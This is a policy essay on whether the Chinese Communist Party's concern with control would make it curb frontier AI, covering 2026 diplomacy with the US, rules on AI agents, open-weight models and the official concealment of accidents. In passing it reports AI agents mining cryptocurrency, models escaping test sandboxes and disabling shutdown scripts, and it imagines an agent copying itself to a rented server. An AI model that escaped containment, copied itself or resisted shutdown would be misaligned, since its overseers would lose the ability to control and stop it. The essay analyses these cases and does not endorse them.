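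In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein likewise predict that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. In the model, such a threat works by making a race less attractive. If throttling cut *s1* from 0.95 to 0.80, a joint stop would have to offer the Party only about 0.65 instead of 0.77. But the threat could also lower *s0* by confirming that a country that falls behind is at America's mercy, which would make the Party keener to catch up.

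Beijing's failure to make a counter-offer is stronger evidence against the fourth premise than its refusal is. If Beijing had wanted a stop on fairer terms, it could have proposed one, such as an equal limit on the largest training runs in both countries in return for an end to the chip controls. In public, Guo called only for the "open and inclusive" development of AI. Chinese diplomats may have gone further in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

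The US government rejected the proposal in the same week as the Chinese government, and each gave the other's conduct as a reason. Trump called the critics of AI "very negative forces" and said that whoever won the AI race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would hand the advantage to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent thought laboratories should answer for what they made but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

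### From the incident channel to the joint guardrails

Xiao (2026), a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China and the United States had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Xi and Trump agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to resume the dialogue.

On 24 September, early in Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He added that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice, according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi instead said that the two countries were able, and had a duty, to keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as some openness to setting limits. China's official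 account of the talks was narrower. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that in it Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work with the United States against the misuse and abuse of AI, both of which concern how people use it.

Trump's claim about China's position may have been half right. If "leaving AI alone" means that neither government limits how fast companies develop it, Beijing had taken the same view ten days earlier.

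*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes two results of the summit on AI, based on a White House fact sheet. One was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November. The name overstates the dialogue's focus on superintelligence, because "super intelligence" was by then Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The other was a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. China's one-page statement confirmed both steps but gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report.

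With such a channel, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing could ask whether it was an attack before deciding how to respond. But the channel does not require either side to build less capable AI. The Party might still have to give something up, because using the channel honestly would mean telling a rival that a Chinese system had escaped. The obligations are undefined, so nobody can yet say whether the Party has agreed to that.

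On 16 November, three days before the next summit in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion the same day. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation that would constrain AI and Xi called for safety coordination between the two countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after they met, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He announced these as "joint guardrails" the following day.

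Bessent described the only substantive part of the agreement, in which both leaders accepted that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise extends an earlier one. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the new promise would work. Bessent meant to reassure when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but the remark also shows how little either side gave up.

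### Whether the two governments behaved differently

The autumn of 2026 was a good time to see whether the Party's priority on control made it more willing than Washington to give up an advantage for safety. The table lists what each government said and did between September and November.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' call for a slowdown | Rejected, because China might win | Rejected, as a way to hold China back |
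| Leaders' words on runaway AI | Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax" | Xi wanted AI "always under human control" |
| Limit on training frontier models | None | None |
| Agreements with the other side | Dialogue, incident channel, human role in military decisions | The same |
| Rules at home | Trump pointed to prosecution by the Justice Department | Tests and registration for public chatbots; new safety guidance |
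| Chips | Tightened export controls | Bought few H200s and built its own |

The two governments differed most in what they said and in their domestic rules. China's rules are stricter, but the binding ones mainly concern content, and the new guidance on self-improving AI is voluntary. Neither government gave up any capability out of fear of losing control of AI, which is what the fourth premise is about.

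Other explanations account for the difference between Chinese and American rhetoric at least as well as the Party's priority on control. A country that is behind gains from global rules that might restrain the leader, and it can endorse "human control" without giving anything up. China also uses such language in its wider diplomacy, especially with poorer countries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI at the time of the September talks. Much of the difference also comes from one man on the American side.

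The two governments may also have refused for different reasons. The United States was ahead and did not trust China to stop, while China did not want to remain behind. Their positions in the race could have led them to act alike even if their fears were quite different, so their refusals do not show whether the Party is especially cautious.

The Party's willingness to give up an advantage might have been clearer if someone had offered China a halt on equal terms, but even then its priority on control could have got in the way. Each side would need to verify that the other had stopped, perhaps by letting foreign inspectors into data centres and the records of training runs. Any government would dislike that, but accepting it would be harder for a party that treats political security as the lifeline of the state and keeps its citizens from organising outside its reach. Its record on nuclear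 weapons is not encouraging. China has refused to join talks on limiting its arsenal, and in July 2024 it suspended even preliminary arms control consultations with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

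## Whether control over companies gives control over their AI systems

The fifth premise of the control argument is that the Party's leaders could make Chinese companies comply. The Party has more ways to do this than most governments do, but an obedient company can still lose control of its AI. Alibaba had been through two years of fines and political pressure before its agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency, and the company's obedience to the Party had no effect on what the agent did.

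### What the Party can do to an AI company

The CAC decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. It adapted this registration system from its rules on recommendation algorithms, and Singer and Sheehan note that its staff learned from the earlier rules which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. Officials can also stop a product after its launch, as they did when they ordered app stores to remove Didi.

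The Party works inside companies through its committees and sometimes through shares. Reuters reported in 2021 that a firm owned by state bodies had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. A Party committee usually has less formal power than a director, but its secretary can pass on instructions from higher Party bodies and report on what managers are planning.

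Officials also try to keep people and technology in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that the travelers would give away secrets. In 2026, after a state review, officials blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets the decision as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as a strategically sensitive industry.

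| Lever | What it can achieve | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Delay or prevent a public launch | How the system behaves outside the tests |
| Party committee | Warn officials of a company's plans and press managers to follow policy | Whether the engineers understand their own system |
| State director | Oppose a project in the boardroom | Whether an approved project is safe |
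| Travel limits and takeover reviews | Keep knowledge and ownership in China | Anything a system does inside China |
| Order to halt a product | Shut down a service on the company's servers | Copies on other people's computers |

The party's means of controlling companies all act on people or on the business, not directly on a trained model. A model consists of numbers set by training, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion of them. Engineers cannot search these numbers for one that determines whether people can stop the system. They can only train it further and test it, and the tests may not resemble the situations it later encounters.

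Suppose a Party secretary tells a laboratory's chief engineer that the next model must never resist shutdown. The engineer trains it on thousands of suitable examples, it passes every test, and the engineer reports success. Both people have done what the Party wanted, but neither can be sure how the model will behave during a week-long task unlike any of the tests.

Orders can also be too vague to carry out. Singer and Sheehan cite a requirement that recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy", which nobody could enforce. An order to keep AI "always under human control" would have the same weakness until someone turned it into specific tests.

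### Stopping is easier to enforce than being careful

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what the Party orders. If it told companies not to train models above a certain size, it would only need to find out whether anyone was training one, not how such a model would behave. A large training run uses thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and a team of well-known specialists, all of which a determined state could monitor. Some Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, where inspection would be harder, but their managers and most of their staff are within the Party's reach.

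An order to build powerful AI and keep it under control is much harder to enforce, because the company may try its best and fail. The Party could require alarms, tests and limits on what a system may do, which would probably lower the risk, but ordering companies to solve the remaining technical problems would not guarantee that they could.

The Party's control over companies therefore makes holding back feasible, but it does much less to reduce *p*, the chance in the model that the Party's AI escapes if it pushes ahead. So the fifth premise is strongest if the Party accepts the sacrifice that the fourth premise requires. If its leaders refuse to slow down, they have to rely on their engineers to keep AI under control, as American leaders do.

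Lower-level officials may also have goals that differ from the central leadership's. Since 2017, provinces and cities have competed to attract AI companies with subsidies and research parks, and a mayor who has funded a laboratory has little reason to close it.

### How the state reacted to OpenClaw

In early 2026 the state had to deal with a popular agent that no Chinese company had made. OpenClaw, open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, came out in November 2025. It uses a language model to clear a person's inbox, book restaurants and check in for flights. Chen, the minister of state security, later warned about such "lobsters", a nickname that comes from OpenClaw's mascot.

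On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that default or careless settings in OpenClaw exposed users to cyberattacks and data leaks, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 10 March the national computer emergency team called the default settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*).

At about the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about the software. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on anonymous sources, some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required prior approval. One source said the ban extended to the families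 of military personnel.

More warnings followed within days. On 13 March, a centre under the police ministry said that many OpenClaw installations were open to the public internet (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). Two days later, an industry association warned financial companies about fraud (MLex, 2026, *China industry body warns of security, fraud risks from OpenClaw AI agent*).

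The state went from a first warning about OpenClaw to bans in its own offices in about five weeks, but the software spread faster. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had already launched their own versions, and cloud companies offered one-click installation. Schaefer of Trivium China said regulators usually respond to new technology with "extraordinary speed" but that adoption of agents was still outpacing them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Meanwhile, Shenzhen's Longgang district was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw.

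The state had no company behind OpenClaw to summon, so it banned the agent for its own staff and machines, which it could command most easily. The ban did not stop private citizens from installing the agent at home. Officials could have ordered Chinese cloud companies to withdraw their versions, but they seem to have preferred safer use to no use.

The official warnings were about hackers and leaks, not failures like the one described by a user who complained that the agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages. Bloomberg did mention a worry in Beijing about "loss of control" over a potentially ground-breaking technology, but this was a worry about political control. Bloomberg compared it to the Party's earlier fear of companies such as Alibaba, which had gathered so much data that they seemed a threat to the government.

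In July, the vulnerability database raised similar concerns about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026), it said the software could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without consent. It advised users to remove the software or install a newer version.

Some of the database's advice on OpenClaw would also help against a disobedient agent. It included giving the agent as few permissions as possible, never running it from an administrator's account and never turning off its logs. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whether a hacker told it to or it decided to itself. The episode is therefore better evidence that the state can contain autonomous software in its own offices than that the state fears such software.

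### What the agent guidelines require

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the main planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), presents them as part of the "AI plus" campaign to spread AI. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. Of the guidelines' 38 points, 19 are about uses for agents, from farming to courts, and ten are about safety and governance.

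The agencies divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that the agent may make with the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make alone. They also want users to know about the agent's own decisions and to have the final say over them. For example, a company might let its agent draft an invoice, require approval before it sends one and forbid it to change the company's bank details.

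The user's final say is only useful if the user can keep up. If an agent acted every five seconds and a clerk needed ten seconds to judge each action, checking an hour of the agent's work would take two hours. In practice, people will approve actions in batches or stop looking unless the agent asks only about the few that matter. In that case, they depend on the agent to recognise which ones do.

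The point that comes closest to loss of control calls for tools that make it easier to discover improper behaviour, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. If an agent began paying the wrong suppliers, the tools would have to detect the pattern, interrupt the agent, stop further payments and get the money back. Recovery is often the hardest step, because some actions, such as sending a confidential email, can't be undone. The Straits Times described this as a requirement on developers, but in the translation it is a research and development aim with no deadline or test, and it appears in a point about improving the tools developers use.

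The guidelines are a policy document and set no penalties. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and other regulators are to decide where agents may work and to apply registration, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mainly on companies' own assessments and platforms' rules. The agencies support compulsory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, but these have not yet been written.

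Other Chinese measures on agents also vary in how binding they are. Cullen International's *The rise of AI agents in China* (2026), a regulatory analysis from April, calls China the first country to regulate agents specifically and mentions amendments to the cybersecurity law and binding standards. TC260's guide to deploying agents safely is non-binding practical advice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

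### Can limits outside the AI do the work?

Many Chinese experts think stories of agents escaping control assume unlimited resources and permissions, according to Geopolitechs. In their view, people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and switch it off if necessary. This is the strongest argument that control over companies could become control over AI, since the state could order every company to impose such limits without anyone having to understand how the model works internally.

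For ordinary agents the argument is persuasive. A shopping agent with a 500-yuan card can waste at most 500 yuan. But the limits have to hold even when an agent tries to get around them, and people make mistakes when setting them up. Both ROME and OpenAI's models found ways out of closed environments, and TC260's September warning shows that at least some Chinese specialists do not assume the limits will hold.

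### Kimi K3 leaves a test environment

In another case, the American cybersecurity research firm Frontier Security announced on 6 August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had got out of a closed test environment. Moonshot had released K3 in July, and the model ranked fourth among 189 in one independent comparison.

Frontier Security found that Moonshot's K3 model had broken out of a testing environment developed by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, unlike some American models in similar incidents. Yaron Singer, who runs Frontier Security, said K3 lacked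 guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model".

Neither Moonshot nor the British institute immediately commented, and Bloomberg reported no reaction from Beijing. Five weeks later, Chen wrote about AI and hacking and named only American models as dangers.

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the finding set off a dispute over whether K3's guardrails or the test's configuration was at fault. If the test environment had a gap, K3's exit was partly a human mistake. It would be more worrying if K3 had clear signs that the outside was off limits and left anyway. In either case, this happened in a test, and nobody lost the ability to stop the model.

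British and American government testers had examined K3's hacking ability two weeks earlier, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, on tests that included turning a known software weakness into a working attack. The scores do not quite contradict Frontier Security, because a weaker model that rarely refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that often refuses.

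### A released model cannot be recalled

An American company whose closed model misbehaves can correct it or switch it off for every customer, because the model runs on the company's own servers. Moonshot's K3 is an open-weight model. Moonshot can publish a better version, but it cannot alter the copies that other people have downloaded, see how they use them or stop anyone from training the safeguards out of them.

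Once others have downloaded a model, the Party can't control their copies through the company that made it. If the CAC ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3, the company could close its own service and Chinese websites could delete the files, but a laboratory in Brazil that had downloaded them would still have its copy. The "product recalls" in the agent guidelines would work for an agent that runs on a company's servers, but not for a model that other people have stored on their own.

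The size of the largest models limits this problem. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few people own such equipment, so a state could watch the companies and universities that do. But it could do this only within its own borders, and smaller models need much less memory.

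Open weights therefore fit poorly with a wish for total control. Users can remove a model's censorship, which weakens political control, and the developer can no longer correct the model, which weakens human control. If the Party's leaders thought current models might escape everyone's control, they would have good reason to ban open releases first, since no later order can reverse them. Instead, the agencies that wrote the agent guidelines encourage companies and universities to join open-source projects on agents.

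### Why China releases them anyway

One official reason is international influence, which the agencies say open-source work on agents should increase. China presents its cheap, open models as an alternative to American ones that customers can only rent. In a September 2026 essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li praises Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu for releasing their best models' weights. These models cost much less to use than comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth as much, and Zhou sees this as a challenge to companies that profit from keeping their models closed.

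Companies also gain commercially. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Developers who build on a free model may later pay for its maker's services, and a company that is short of chips needs fewer of them when customers run its models on their own hardware.

Chinese developers argue that openness has security benefits too, because defenders can inspect and adapt a model. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models after more restricted American models had proved less useful. Open release also lets outsiders look for faults that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. But finding a fault in an open model does not remove it from the copies already in use.

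The risks grow as the models improve. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3, also open, scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software weaknesses, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Chen had named Claude Mythos as one of the American models that make cyberattacks easier. So a Chinese company was giving away a model that, on at least one measure, outperformed the kind of system the state security minister considered dangerous.

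Zhou also notes that some models have tried to avoid shutdown in experiments, and cites countries' interest in emergency off switches as a sign that everyone wants AI to be controllable. Zhou does not discuss how an off switch would work on a model that anyone can download.

Beijing's tolerance of open weights suggests that it does not think today's models could escape in a way that matters. It may be right and still change its policy later. If it kept China's most capable models closed despite the commercial loss, that would be much better evidence for the control argument than more speeches about human control.

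### What the companies do about loss of control

Some Chinese companies have made public promises about safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western companies in promising to publish a safety framework, a document describing the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed an industry alliance's voluntary commitments, which included testing models for dangers. But METR, an American evaluation group, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety frameworks in December 2025, and none was Chinese.

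The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's think tank, graded eight companies on safety in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or lower, and so did the American companies Meta and xAI. The institute relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tested carefully but published little would have done badly. Even so, the Chinese companies had given outsiders little reason to think they were well prepared.

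Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside bodies and researchers testing open models, according to The Straits Times. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. The British and American assessment of K3 was an outside test of a Chinese model, but it measured how well K3 could attack software, not whether it would obey an order to stop.

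Domestic incentives may explain some of this, since a company with a limited budget will spend it on the content tests it has to pass.

Chorzempa suggests another reason in his interview with Thompson, which is that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He says they think the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend), and that Chinese laboratories can "piggyback on that work".

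This is a reasonable plan in some ways. American companies publish much of their safety research, both countries use similar training methods, and a follower can learn from the leader's accidents before it builds a system capable of the same ones. But American companies do not have a complete solution to copy. Their models escaped from test environments in 2026. For protection, they also rely partly on watching how customers use a model and cutting off those who abuse it, which is impossible once the model runs on someone else's computer. And a follower only months behind has little time to apply the leader's lessons before it needs them.

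### Plans for AI that improves itself

That delay matters most for recursive self-improvement, because AI that does AI research could shorten the time between generations of models. Chorzempa told Thompson that DeepSeek describes its goal as AGI and Moonshot describes its own as "AGI and globalization", while other laboratories talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention.

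An AI that governs its own improvement is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Companies talk about such plans on earnings calls partly to attract investors, and China's shortage of chips may limit the plans for some time. Still, the companies are openly pursuing something that TC260 described in September as a danger.

State policy also helps laboratories move towards automating AI research. In the May guidelines, the agencies call for agents that can design, write and test software and agents that can plan and carry out scientific experiments. Automated AI research would need the same skills. The guidelines do not treat AI research as a special case, and the chatbot rules exempt internal systems. If a laboratory used agents to design its next model, the Party would have the power to stop the work, but its officials would first have to find out about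 it.

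## How secrecy and weak accountability could hide the danger

Chinese officials can stop a dangerous AI project only if somebody tells them about it, and the people best placed to do so often have reasons to keep quiet. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used this problem as the basis for the main counterargument to the control argument. They do not dispute that Party leaders want control, but argue that a party that punishes bad news may learn very late that it has lost control of something.

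### The case Drexel and Kelley made

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs), Drexel and Kelley (2023) expect AI to follow a pattern similar to that of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. While the world worried about missiles, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and what they call "authoritarian crisis bungling". They set superintelligence aside to discuss nearer accidents, such as trading systems that crash a market or a cyberattack that spreads far beyond its target, and judge the danger of these to be "most severe in China".

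Part of Drexel and Kelley's explanation is that censorship keeps the public from learning from accidents. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, legislators there began work on new safety rules. In China, they write, such accidents soon vanish from the media, causing "disaster amnesia". They link this to a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Decades of rising incomes, which they also mention, could explain that optimism equally well.

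The essay also argues that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the leader. Its most important point for the control argument is that Chinese officials who report trouble put their posts at risk, so they hide it, and small accidents grow. In the 1990s, at least a million people caught HIV through selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many later won promotion.

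Drexel and Kelley argued that much of China's AI regulation exists to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. They were anticipating the objection that China regulates AI more than America does. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely raise public awareness, so they have little reason to come forward.

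CNAS has since repeated the argument. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, called the outsized likelihood of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel wrote that China's poor safety culture was probably a greater danger than the lack of diplomatic agreements. He concluded that America should seek decisive technical superiority, and that spreading American AI might do more for safety than limited deals with Beijing.

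That conclusion has critics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that people use talk of an arms race with China to justify abandoning long-tested methods of judging risk. The complaint fits the 2025 report better than the 2023 essay, in which Drexel and Kelley also urged American companies and the US government to improve their safety work. It concerns how Americans use the argument and does not challenge the claim that Chinese officials hide accidents.

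Part of the 2023 description is out of date. Drexel thought then that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral, but the People's Daily has since printed Zeng Yi's case for slowing down, and TC260 has listed cases of models that disabled their shutdown scripts. Party leaders can now read about the danger in their own press, but that doesn't mean they would hear of a case in their own country.

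### How bad news disappears on its way up

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Hefei finds that an agent has copied itself to a rented server.

1. She tells her manager. The company is about to raise money, and a report would bring inspectors. The manager deletes the copy and records a server fault.
2. An official in the city's internet office hears a rumour. The city has subsidised the company, and his superiors judge him partly on whether his area stays free of incidents. He accepts the explanation.
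3. The province adds up its cities' reports and tells Beijing that it has had a quiet year.
4. The leadership sees calm reports from every province, concludes that its rules are working and lets companies train more capable systems.
5. A second copy, which the manager missed, does damage that nobody can pass off as a server fault. The leadership acts at once, but months after the engineer's discovery.

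Nobody in the example wants AI to escape. Each person is protecting himself or herself from somebody higher up.

Harsher punishment may lead officials to hide more accidents. Suppose an official loses 2 points of career standing if he reports an accident, and 10 if he hides it and is found out. He does better by hiding it whenever he thinks the chance of discovery is below 20%. If Beijing becomes more alarmed and raises the penalty for having an accident to 4 points, the threshold rises to 40%, and more officials will keep quiet. If it instead raises the penalty for hiding one to 20 points, the threshold falls to 10%. A leadership that cares intensely about control can therefore become less informed or better informed, depending on which of the two it punishes more harshly.

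Bad news is also more likely to be lost the more levels of officials it has to pass through. If four levels each pass it on 70% of the time, only 24% of it reaches the top. A free press that uncovered half of what the officials had buried would raise this to 62%. The Party has substitutes for a free press, such as inspection teams and the confidential reports that state journalists write for leaders, but the inspectors and journalists also depend on the Party for their careers.

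The effect on the Party's choices could be large. In the model of the gamble on frontier AI, suppose a party cares only about keeping power. Its chance of doing so is 0.90 if it holds back, and 0.95 if it pushes ahead and its AI stays under control, so it would accept a risk of escape of up to about 5%. If the true risk is 15% but overly optimistic reports have persuaded the Politburo that it is 2%, the party will mistakenly push ahead, and its chance of keeping power will fall from 0.90 to about 0.81.

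### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The Covid-19 outbreak is the case that people on both sides know best, and it followed a serious attempt to prevent this failure. After officials hid the SARS epidemic for about four months from 2002, the government spent $850 million on public health systems intended to stop a repeat, Drexel and Kelley note. One of these systems let hospitals report suspicious cases directly to Beijing.

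| Date | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A hospital doctor, Zhang Jixian, reports unusual pneumonia cases to her district; a commercial laboratory tells another hospital that its sample resembles SARS | Some doctors and district officials |
| 30 December | The city's health commission tells hospitals to report cases and not to release information; the notices leak. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns former classmates in a chat group | The city and, through the leak, Beijing |
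| 31 December | Experts from Beijing arrive. The city announces 27 cases and no clear evidence of spread between people | The public, in part |
| 1–3 January | Police announce that they have dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and make Li sign a reprimand | |
| 7 January | Xi gives instructions on the outbreak at a meeting of the Standing Committee, by his own later account | The top leadership |
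| 6–16 January | The city's official case count does not rise while the city and province hold their annual political meetings | |
| 14 January | The national health minister tells provincial officials in a closed teleconference that this is the gravest challenge since SARS | Senior health officials everywhere |
| 20 January | Zhong Nanshan, a respected lung specialist, says on state television that the virus spreads between people | Everyone |
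| 23 January | Wuhan, a city of 11 million, closes | |

The table shows two different failures. Until the end of December, information stayed at the local level. The new reporting system did not work as its designers intended, because local officials wanted to approve cases before hospitals entered them. According to Chinese press accounts, George Gao, the head of the national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices online, so Beijing found out through a leak that the city had tried to prevent. The distortion continued after the experts arrived. One of them later told Chinese reporters that local officials had not disclosed infections among medical staff, the clearest sign that the virus was spreading between people.

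By mid-January, however, ignorance no longer explains the leadership's silence. Records of the teleconference, later obtained by the Associated Press, show that the leadership was preparing for an epidemic six days before it warned the public. During those days Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of families. According to Drexel and Kelley, seven million people had left the city by 20 January. So the usual account, in which local officials deceived a blameless central government, is only partly right.

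Wuhan's mayor said on state television that he could disclose such information only with authorisation from above. In February the Party replaced its secretaries in the city and the province. In March, after Li had died of the disease, the police withdrew his reprimand. Officials elsewhere could conclude from this either that hiding an outbreak is dangerous or that being in charge where one begins is.

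For AI, the leaders' slowness would matter as much as their ignorance. Their six-day delay allowed thousands of infections. Software can copy itself within minutes, so if they took six days to decide whether to tell the public, the decision might come too late to help.

### What the death ceilings revealed

A single case cannot show how often officials hide things, but economists have found a way to look for concealment in ordinary years. In 2004, after a series of worsening accidents in coal mines and chemical plants, the central government gave each province yearly limits on accidental deaths. The aim was to motivate local officials to reduce deaths, according to *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman. Each province had separate ceilings for different categories of accident, and exceeding one would hold back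 its officials' promotions.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the accidental deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings for those deaths. If officials simply counted deaths, a province with a ceiling of 100 should report 101 about as often as 99, because chance decides such small differences. Instead, in every category, many provinces finished just under their ceiling and few just over it.

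They call this suggestive of manipulation, and they are right to be cautious. A province that had reached 95 deaths by November could close its riskiest mines until January, which would produce the same gap without anyone lying. Some of that probably happened, as the policy intended. But deaths are hard to control that precisely, since one bus crash can kill twenty people on the last day of December, and it is easier to change a report. After a coal mine explosion in Hebei province in July 2008, the owner and local officials hid about 35 deaths for nearly three months, and the owner paid journalists to keep quiet.

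Some of the study's findings also favour the Party's methods. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that gave safety incentives to city officials as well, which suggests that targets work better when each level has a reason to meet them. But each level then also has a reason to hide deaths, which could explain some of the fall. Fisman and Wang found no sign that provinces inflated their figures, although a province far below its limit could have gained by doing so, because a year's deaths helped to set the next year's ceiling.

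Officials' figures were therefore least reliable near the limit, where the leadership most needed them to be right. A target for AI escapes would probably make reporting even less reliable. The natural target is zero, so the first escape would already exceed it, and the official in charge would have no honest way to meet the target.

The Party might well manage AI in this way. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter, reports that at a Politburo study session in February 2025 the leadership classed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and workplace safety. This puts AI under a large bureaucracy with inspectors and experience, but also exposes it to that bureaucracy's habits.

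Political connections can also weaken safety enforcement. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers elsewhere. The pattern also held within individual companies over time. In years without deaths, connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations than others, but in years with fatal accidents they received as many. Inspectors apparently treated them leniently until a worker died. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to win promotion.

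Leading AI companies are as well connected as any in China. An inspector who finds a weakness in a laboratory whose founder has met Xi must decide whether to report it before anything has gone wrong, which is when connected companies were treated most leniently.

### Where Chinese safety has improved

Chinese workplaces are much safer than they were twenty years ago, despite concealment. By the official count, almost 7,000 coal miners died in 2002 and 316 in 2019, while output more than doubled. Officials certainly hid some deaths, but most of the fall must be real, because to fake it they would have had to go from hiding some deaths to hiding about 95% of them. The government also shut thousands of small mines, and big mines brought in better machinery.

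China's civil nuclear record also doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the Chernobyl comparison. China connected its first nuclear power station to the grid in 1991 and now runs about sixty reactors. According to the Chinese authorities, none has had an event above level 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs to 7. Within a week of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new plants for more than a year. The leadership acted quickly, and at some cost, on a danger that had appeared in another country, which is the response one would hope for with AI.

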